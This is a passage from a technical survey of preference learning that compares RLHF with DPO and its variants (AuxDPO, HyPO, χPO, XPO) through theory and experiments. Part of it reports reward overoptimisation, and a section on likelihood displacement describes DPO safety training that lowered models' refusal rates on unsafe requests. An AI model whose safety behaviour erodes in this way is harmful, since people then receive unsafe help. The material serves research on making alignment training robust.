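The example rules out several simpler explanations for DPO's failure. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, data is plentiful, the optimisation is exact, and the starting policy gives every response a reasonable probability. The only problems are the policy's single parameter and the uneven comparisons.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, based on the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy when β is large and the policy stays near the reference policy. In the example, θ shifts probability between responses 1 and 2, so near θ = 0 only the difference between their rewards affects the best θ. Adding the same amount to both rewards, or changing the reward of response 3, therefore doesn't affect the best θ.

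AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an extra score, δ, which it adds to the implicit reward in the DPO loss and trains along with the policy. The δ scores may vary only in ways that would leave RLHF's policy unchanged. This means that the average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the reference policy's responses must be zero, where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, this forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and extra scores of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The implicit rewards give θ = −0.05, the same answer as optimising the true reward. Because the implicit rewards and extra scores together fit every pair exactly, the result no longer depends on how often annotators compare each pair, provided that the comparisons link all three responses.

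The proof covers only sufficiently large β. In a numerical test of the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, DPO lowered the expected reward from 2.00 to about 1.90, and AuxDPO raised it to 2.20. DPO's result matches β = 1. At that value, the RLHF optimum in the class is at a θ of about −1.0, but AuxDPO stopped at −0.5, as the large-β approximation predicts.

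The team also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It improved accuracy more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with ten options each, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4%. Training on a general preference dataset raised its score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training instead on part of MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's lead was particularly clear when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This fits the theory, because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards.

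The full-scale results are a looser check of the theory. With billions of trainable parameters and far fewer training responses, δ = 0 may be the only exact solution to the constraint on the training data, and AuxDPO would then reduce to DPO. The implementation for large models replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keeps δ away from zero, so some of the gain may come from something other than the mechanism in the proof. The tests also had no RLHF baseline, although AuxDPO is supposed to reach RLHF's policy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

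### Limits on the reward model and on the policy

The counterexample favours RLHF because it limits the policy but not the reward model. In practice the reward model may be the more limited of the two, as with InstructGPT, whose reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO in four cases, defined by whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy. The comparison assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and scores each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

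| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimal policy; RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Either can win, depending on the problem |

A small example shows how RLHF outperforms DPO when only the policy is limited. There are again three responses, now with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The policy comes from the same family as before, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 raise θ, and comparisons of responses 2 and 3 lower it by the same amount, so DPO leaves the policy uniform, with a score of 0.67. RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the family, which puts nearly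 all its probability on one of the two good responses. At β = 0.1, this policy scores about 0.89. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this example depends on a symmetric reward and only shows DPO failing to improve the policy, while in their own example DPO makes it worse.

In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs throughout training, and these pairs receive new preference labels. Shi and colleagues tested numerically whether this would help, using a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. Online DPO ended at the same policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective closer to RLHF's. The new labels were accurate, but the new pairs still pulled θ equally in both directions.

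DPO does better when the reward model is restricted and the policy is not. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score response 3 as the average of the other two. It can't represent the true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and its best fit to the comparisons gives all three responses the same score. RLHF then has nothing to optimise and leaves the policy uniform. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and reaches the optimal policy, which scores 0.96 at β = 0.1.

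When neither the reward model class nor the policy class can represent the true reward, but both can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO give the same policy, much as in the equivalence theorems. Fresh data can help in this case. In an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, online DPO found a better policy than either method because sampling from the current policy changed which errors in the fitted reward counted most. If one class can express more than the other, either method can do better, and even a more flexible reward model can hurt RLHF. These are existence proofs, and some of the gaps are tiny. In the example where the more flexible reward model hurts RLHF, the two policies differ in score by less than 0.00001.

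An earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues also favoured DPO when the reward model is inadequate. They found that RLHF then has a constant extra error, while DPO's extra error is proportional to β times the divergence between the best policy in its class and the unrestricted optimum. They concluded that DPO users could shrink this error by choosing a suitable β. However, the optimum also changes with β, and by the identity used to derive DPO, β times this divergence equals the difference in score between the optimum and the best policy in the class. A smaller β therefore removes the error only if the class contains nearly optimal policies.

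Shi and colleagues argue that, in practice, a reward model is more likely to be able to represent the true reward than a policy of the same size is to represent the optimal policy, because the optimal policy can be complicated even when the reward is simple. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for an early token has to reflect the rewards of all the ways the response might continue and how likely the reference policy is to write each of them.

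The researchers tested the four cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF performed better than online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO performed better when only the reward model was weak and when both were weak. The researchers attribute the last result to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The results match the theory, although the experiment is small and uses a regression loss instead of PPO for RLHF.

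### Sparse rewards and limited data

Even when both classes are adequate, a reward model may need less data than a policy. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses. The model describes the first token by d features, but only k of them, far fewer than d, directly affect its reward. The policy's preference for a first token must also account for the value of the second tokens that may follow. In their construction this value depends on many features, so the policy has to learn many numbers while the reward model needs only a few.

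They measure the squared error in the predicted reward differences, averaged over the training pairs. Leaving out constants, with n pairs the bounds are:

- for RLHF's reward model, an error of at most √(k log d / n);
- for DPO's implicit reward, an error of at least d/n in the worst case.

The bounds show that RLHF has lower error than DPO only when RLHF's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound, so the number of pairs, n, must be below about d²/(k log d). The proof also needs a minimum amount of data, which under its assumptions grows no faster than d. With 1,000 features (d), of which 10 matter (k), the upper limit on n is about 14,500 pairs. At 5,000 pairs, RLHF's error is at most 0.12 and DPO's is at least 0.20. At 50,000 pairs, the same bounds are 0.04 and 0.02, so they no longer show which method is better.

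Separate bounds on the final policy show that RLHF loses at most (k log d / n)^(1/4) in score and DPO loses at least d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Ignoring these factors, the bounds guarantee that RLHF loses less than DPO only below about d^(4/3)/(k log d)^(1/3) preference pairs, or about 2,400 in the same example. RLHF is therefore guaranteed a better policy over a much narrower range of sample sizes than it is guaranteed a better reward estimate.

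The result also depends on how RLHF fits the reward, because the proof uses an estimator with a penalty that favours rewards with few nonzero weights. RLHF normally uses ordinary maximum likelihood, for which Shi and colleagues cite a bound of about d/n, the same rate as DPO's. The proof also gives both methods the correct weights for the second token in advance. So it shows that a separate reward model can take advantage of a simple reward, but a standard reward model would need some other tendency towards simple solutions to get the same benefit.

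An experiment with GPT-2-large compared a standard reward model with a DPO policy, both trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. The reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer, for judgements of both safety and overall quality. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason.

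### Why a separate reward model helped in summarisation

Swamy and colleagues suggest that a more general version of this idea explains why RLHF often beats DPO. Their evidence is the summarisation experiment mentioned earlier, in which both methods started from the same Pythia model and learned from the same human preference pairs. For the two-stage method, the current policy wrote 25 summaries of each Reddit post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO training. Unlike the online DPO that Shi and colleagues study, this procedure adds no new human judgements. Both methods used the same settings, so only the training pairs differed.

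With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate against reference summaries was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. Running DPO for twice as long did not close the gap. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO, although both had learned from the same preference pairs.

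The team considered five other explanations:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** But the reward model that labels them learned only from the original pairs, so they add no information about what people prefer.
- **DPO does not stay close enough to the reference policy.** Both methods used the same form of penalty in these experiments. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap.
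- **The two-stage method has an easier optimisation problem.** Both methods used the same optimiser. Extra samples might still make the search easier, but nearly tripling the number of training examples with new prompts barely improved the results.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The team repeated the experiment with pairs written only by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of training with the reward model still improved the DPO policy.
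- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** Standard reward models did rank unfamiliar summaries better, but they were also more accurate on new pairs of the familiar kind. Something must already be different before the responses become unfamiliar.

The tests do not rule out a contribution from any of these factors, and Swamy and colleagues accept that poor regularisation in particular probably plays a part. They think the best explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a model can learn to judge routes from data showing only that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but learning a policy directly from preferences requires data that show the best direction at every junction.

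On this hypothesis, RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward that fits the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for that reward. It therefore searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches the whole policy class. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under realizability assumptions, RLHF gives the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to this smaller set. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than training a reward model first. The hypothesis also assumes that the reward model needs fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. There is evidence that neural networks learn this way, which would explain how a reward model could have an advantage over a policy with an almost identical network.

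Two experiments tested the hypothesis on tasks where the gap should disappear. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which required very little planning, and the two-stage method improved on DPO by only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference could simply write it out. The reward model brought no improvement here. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its ceiling.

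Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for a better method to stand out. A reward model for ROUGE-L has to score summaries of new posts without seeing the reference summaries, so it may fail to help because its scores are inaccurate. Results on reward model size support the hypothesis more directly. If summaries are easy to judge, a small reward model should work about as well as a large one. When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one brought no clear benefit.

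The hypothesis also predicts that RLHF's advantage will vanish with enough human data, because the preferences would then determine the best policy directly. The gap instead stays steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is far too small for the effect to appear, so the prediction remains untested.

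## When the preference data miss the responses that matter

Even a policy that can represent any distribution can go wrong if the preference pairs omit some responses it might give. The DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair, so it doesn't measure how much probability the policy has moved to responses outside the data.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B probability 0.45 each and C 0.10, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and −3. Annotators have compared only A and B, and 73% of them chose A. With β = 1, DPO reaches its lowest possible loss as soon as the policy gives A 2.72 times as much probability as B. All three trained policies in this table do that:

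| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Trained, C unchanged | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Trained, half on C | 0.37, 0.13, 0.50 | 0.58 | −1.13 | −1.70 |
| Trained, nearly all on C | 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 | 0.58 | −2.85 | −4.90 |

The last policy almost always gives the worst response, which no annotator saw. The loss does not favour the second row over the fourth, so the outcome depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network generalises.

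### Two coverage conditions

Let μ(y|x) be the probability that data collection draws response y for prompt x. The data cover a policy π with constant C if

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

If the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data never exceeds K, the reward estimate's mean squared error on the policy's responses is at most K times its mean squared error on the data. In the example, μ gives response C probability zero, so the ratio has no finite bound for a policy that ever answers C.

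*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to separate DPO from RLHF. It assumes that the reference policy generates the data and that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Global coverage* requires a single constant C to bound the ratio for every possible policy. One such policy always gives the response that is least likely under the reference policy, so every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/C. There are about 10²⁵⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens, so C would have to be at least that large.

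Under global coverage, DPO's score (true reward minus the KL penalty) falls short of the best possible by at most a constant multiple of C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a policy can have a small ε and a score of minus infinity.

Their proof uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never gives. It starts from the optimal policy and lowers the implicit rewards of the other two responses by 0.1 each. The difference between them is unchanged, so the policy still fits every pair perfectly, and ε is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1 this change multiplies both probabilities by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the remaining 63% has to go to the third response, which makes the KL penalty infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be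 finite but could still be very large.

RLHF needs only *local coverage*, a constant that holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. RLHF computes its KL penalty on samples from the current policy, so the penalty grows when the policy moves to unseen responses. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, and its shortfall is at most a multiple of the local constant times √ε.

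The limit on the scores is essential. In the table's example, a reward model that mistakenly scored C 5 points above A would lead RLHF to the fourth row as well. If the model fits the comparisons of A and B but can output only scores between −1 and 1, its worst possible mistake about C gives C a probability of 31%. Song and colleagues consider unbounded scores unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

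Local coverage can still be a demanding condition on the data. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20. Even at a divergence of 2, a response with probability 0.1 under the policy can be hundreds of millions of times rarer under the reference policy.

Song and colleagues use this analysis to propose a simple fix, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled samples to the usual DPO loss. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% compared with DPO, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO's summaries still scored below published PPO results, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage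 may not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, overoptimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the training data for a second reward model, and the researchers tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model.

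DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), a team that included some of DPO's inventors, found much the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) pulls the gap in implicit reward towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed margin. They trained each combination of loss and model size at seven values of β, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own on 256 held-out posts.

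As the divergence from the reference policy grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged furthest and got worse almost immediately. Win rates fell less with IPO than with the other two losses, and at the largest model size they fell little or not at all.

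The win rates also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues used for RLHF, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports the hump shape more than this formula. The study had no RLHF runs for comparison, so it can't show which approach deteriorates sooner.

A developer could easily miss the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Length is part of the problem, since the implicit rewards of smaller models tracked summary length more closely. But correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the models must have been exploiting something else too.

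Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference pairs constraining the policy too little. For example, if one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁, a policy that splits its probability evenly between the two minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to an unseen y₃. They tested this on a small decision tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths in neither the demonstrations nor the pair, although the amounts varied a lot from run to run.

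### Likelihood displacement

Unseen responses can gain probability only if other responses lose it, and the preferred responses are often among those that do. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even as the loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.01, the pair's loss still improves.

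The probability of preferred responses can fall while the model improves. DPO usually starts from a model fine-tuned on those responses, so almost any movement away from that model lowers their average log-probability. In the Reddit experiments, win rates at first improved as this happened. Song and colleagues built a case where the fall is desirable. They described 100 responses with 16 features and drew preference pairs from only 50 of the responses. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, so the pairs were enough to identify an unseen response as the best. DPO raised that response's probability while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data. When the team removed the shared features, DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the data no longer showed which of them were good.

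Razin and colleagues call displacement *catastrophic* when the probability goes to much worse responses. They produced it using one-word answers to prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
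|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |

The drop in the last row is the largest but does no harm, because the probability goes to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing. The first three rows are more worrying. Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

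The reason lies in how a language model scores tokens. It computes an internal vector for the context and multiplies it by a vector for each token. To prefer "No" to "Never", DPO shifts the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose for simplicity that each vector is a single number, −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". The difference is then 0.5, and adding this to the context number changes the scores by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained more than either. What "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out of the difference, and the remainder can point towards the opposite meaning. (Training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.)

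For longer responses, the theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and models trained on higher-scoring groups always lost more probability on the preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

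The same effect can undo safety training. The researchers used DPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, solely to make them refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and the researchers ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new requests.

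Three changes prevented this. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred responses, stopped the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates further. Human-labelled pairs from a varied set of models also caused no displacement. However, filtering discards most of the data, because refusal rates dropped again when more than 15% of the pairs were kept.

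Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight families of open models on a public safety dataset. DPO and a safety-specific variant, SafeDPO, made the models much harder to misuse, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. IPO avoided most of these side effects but added little safety. When the researchers tracked preferred responses in Gemma 2, they saw marked displacement with both DPO and SafeDPO. Displacement accompanied too many refusals here but too few in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, so its practical effect evidently depends on the pairs and the starting model.

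Their own loss, Suan, adds a penalty when the probability of either recorded response rises above or falls below its reference value. It came close to DPO on safety while preserving answer quality and avoiding excessive refusals. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because the researchers tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods. Suan's penalty applies only to recorded responses, so unlike HyPO, it doesn't directly limit how the policy divides probability among the others.

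### A stronger penalty for fixed data

When no new labels are available, the safest course is to distrust reward estimates for responses that the data barely cover. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to guard against errors in these estimates. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reward for one rare response is overestimated, the policy can therefore end up giving that response most of the time.

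Their alternative is based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses. This average measures coverage and limits how much larger the reward error can be on the new policy's responses than on the reference policy's, so the penalty rises with the possible error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than roughly 11 times as likely as under the reference policy.

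The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy. It also clips very large differences. The added z contributes the χ² penalty, and the logarithm contributes a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the derivation of DPO still works.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with four responses. In one version, the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a safe response with reward 0.5, 0.05 to an excellent one with reward 1, 0.05 to a bad one with reward 0, and 0.4 to another with reward 0. A small dataset may well contain neither of the two rare responses, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the bad response a probability of 94%, and the expected true reward falls from 0.30 under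 the reference policy to 0.03. With the same error, χPO gives the bad response 26% and the safe one 72%, and the expected true reward rises to 0.36.

A larger β would prevent DPO's failure here, raising its expected reward to about 0.33 at β = 0.5, but it would also limit DPO's gains where the reward estimate is right. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no β balances these two errors well for DPO.

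Their main theorem compares χPO with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs, the shortfall in true reward is at most a multiple of √(C* · log|Π| / n), where C* measures how well the data cover π* and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Coverage of the policies that χPO would otherwise have to rule out no longer matters. The guarantee requires the following:

- People follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reference policy generates the pairs.
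- The policy class contains the optimal policy for the new penalty.
- The differences in implicit reward have a known bound.
- β suits C*, which the developer doesn't know. A choice that ignores C* replaces it with its square in the bound.

The multiple also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as it does in other analyses based on Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues prove that the fine-tuning term, which helped in the refusal experiment, provides no comparable guarantee for general policy classes. And χPO can't find the excellent response in the example, because the data contain no evidence about it.

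### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO, also called on-policy DPO, addresses missing responses directly. People or an AI judge label each new batch of pairs from the current policy. If the policy in the three-response example drifts towards C, the next batch will contain C, and the annotators can reject it.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why collecting new comparisons from the current policy can work so much better than using a fixed dataset. Each round brings the policy closer to the optimal one, so its responses cover the optimal policy's responses better and the next batch is more informative. Let C be the initial policy's coverage constant, defined using features of the responses, and let ε be the error the developer will accept. On-policy DPO needs about C · ln(1/ε) comparisons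 in total, whereas any method limited to pairs from the initial policy needs about C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring other constant factors, on-policy DPO needs about 4.6 · C comparisons and the limited methods need 10,000 · C.

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, accurate labels and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalisation. If the policy class can't represent the optimum, some error remains even with new data, as in the online DPO example of the previous section. In experiments with language models, on-policy DPO outperformed training on fixed data and improved steadily from round to round.

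One round of on-policy data may not be enough. Razin and colleagues trained Llama on a single batch of pairs drawn from its own responses, and it became less likely to refuse. A second round could have included the harmful answers that had become more likely and labelled them as worse.

Each batch must also contain at least about C comparisons before the fast rate applies, and C can be enormous if the initial policy almost never gives the best responses. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that this obstacle is real by constructing a problem with only two responses. On this problem, on-policy DPO with one new comparison per round has a constant chance of staying well short of the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The policy rarely or never tries the better response, so it can't learn that this response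 is better.

The XPO method makes the policy explore deliberately. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. XPO then adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which pushes the policy towards responses it has not tried. The added term is close to the fine-tuning term with its sign reversed. Caution about unfamiliar responses protects the policy when the dataset is fixed, but when new labels are available, new comparisons soon correct mistaken guesses.

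After T rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most a constant multiple of √(C_cov · log|Π| / T), up to logarithmic factors. C_cov is the constant that the best possible data distribution would achieve for the whole policy class, so it doesn't depend on which responses the reference policy produces. In problems with two responses, it is at most 2. The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimum and that the policies' probability ratios are bounded. It also assumes exact optimisation, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks, and exploration matters most when β is small.

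The experimental evidence for XPO is thin. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and an AI judge, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the exploration term. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues report that changing the random seed can shift such scores by 3 to 4 points, so these gaps could be due to chance.

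## Implicit and explicit reward models compared as judges of new responses

Developers use reward models to pick the best of several samples, label new preference pairs and filter training data. They can use a DPO policy's implicit reward for the same tasks. Accuracy, the usual measure for both kinds of reward, is the share of new preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A tie counts as half, and random guessing gives 50%.

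### A controlled comparison

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds of score while holding almost everything else equal. They trained one explicit and one implicit reward model from each of six instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model's score is the dot product of a trained vector and the network's internal vector for the whole prompt and response. The implicit model's score is DPO's log-ratio of probabilities. Both kinds fitted over 99% of the training pairs.

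The team trained the models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts for which GPT-4 chose between responses. They tested the models on 200 new UltraFeedback pairs, then on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They call these changes token-level shifts because they change the words but keep the meaning. For shifts of subject, they used mathematics and code pairs from *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test set for reward models, and more mathematics from RewardMATH.

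The table gives average accuracy over the six models, with three runs each. The last two columns count the runs, out of 18, in which one kind of model led by more than one percentage point.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit ahead | Implicit ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 2 |
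| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 13 |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones whenever the subject stayed the same, and matched or beat them when it changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues think the ordinary UltraFeedback test resembles a mild token-level shift, since new responses make similar points to the training responses in different words. Paraphrasing also lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points.

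The team then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of model scored 97% on new RewardMATH pairs, but on the RewardBench mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The implicit models had done much better on those pairs after training on general chat. One possible reason for such swings is that *RewardBench* matches reference solutions with incorrect solutions written by a model, so a reward model can do well or badly by reacting to style. On UltraFeedback pairs, both kinds of mathematics-trained model were at or below chance, so their similar scores there are uninformative. On code, the implicit models again scored higher, with 74.0% against 60.4%.

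### Why implicit rewards follow particular words

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. They assume that the network's internal vectors stay fixed and that only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

η · g · ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where η is the learning rate, each h is the internal vector for a prompt and response, and g is σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), the same factor as in DPO's training steps. The words of the new response matter only through its internal vector, and these vectors tend to encode meaning.

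For example, suppose each internal vector is a single number: 1 for the answer "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −1 for "no" and −0.8 for "nope". Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" raises the score of "certainly" by 1.8 units of η · g and lowers that of "nope" by 1.6, so the model also learns to rank "certainly" above "nope" without training on that pair.

An implicit reward model learns nothing about how to rank "certainly" against "nope". When the internal vectors are fixed and answers are one word long, the training step changes only the token vectors for "yes" and "no". The probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" may change, but their ratio doesn't, so their implicit rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen one-word answers stays at exactly 50% in this setting, however long training lasts. They also prove that the explicit model does better if the internal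 vectors are well organised. It eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the widest-margin dividing line through the training vectors ranks correctly.

With longer answers, an implicit reward can do worse than chance, because words that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability. The effect of a chosen training response on a new response is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each. Every term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient:

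ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s

Here p is the probability of the new response's token in the training context, q is the probability of the training token in the new context, and s is the overlap between the two next-token distributions, computed by multiplying each token's two probabilities and summing the products. Suppose the model assigns "sure" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each in both contexts and spreads the remaining 0.2 thinly over other tokens. Then s is about 0.32. If the training response contains "sure", the coefficient is 0.52 for a new response that also says "sure" and −0.48 for one that says "certainly". Raising the reward of one synonym therefore lowers the reward of the other. The signs reverse for rejected responses, so training can raise the reward of a rejected word's synonym.

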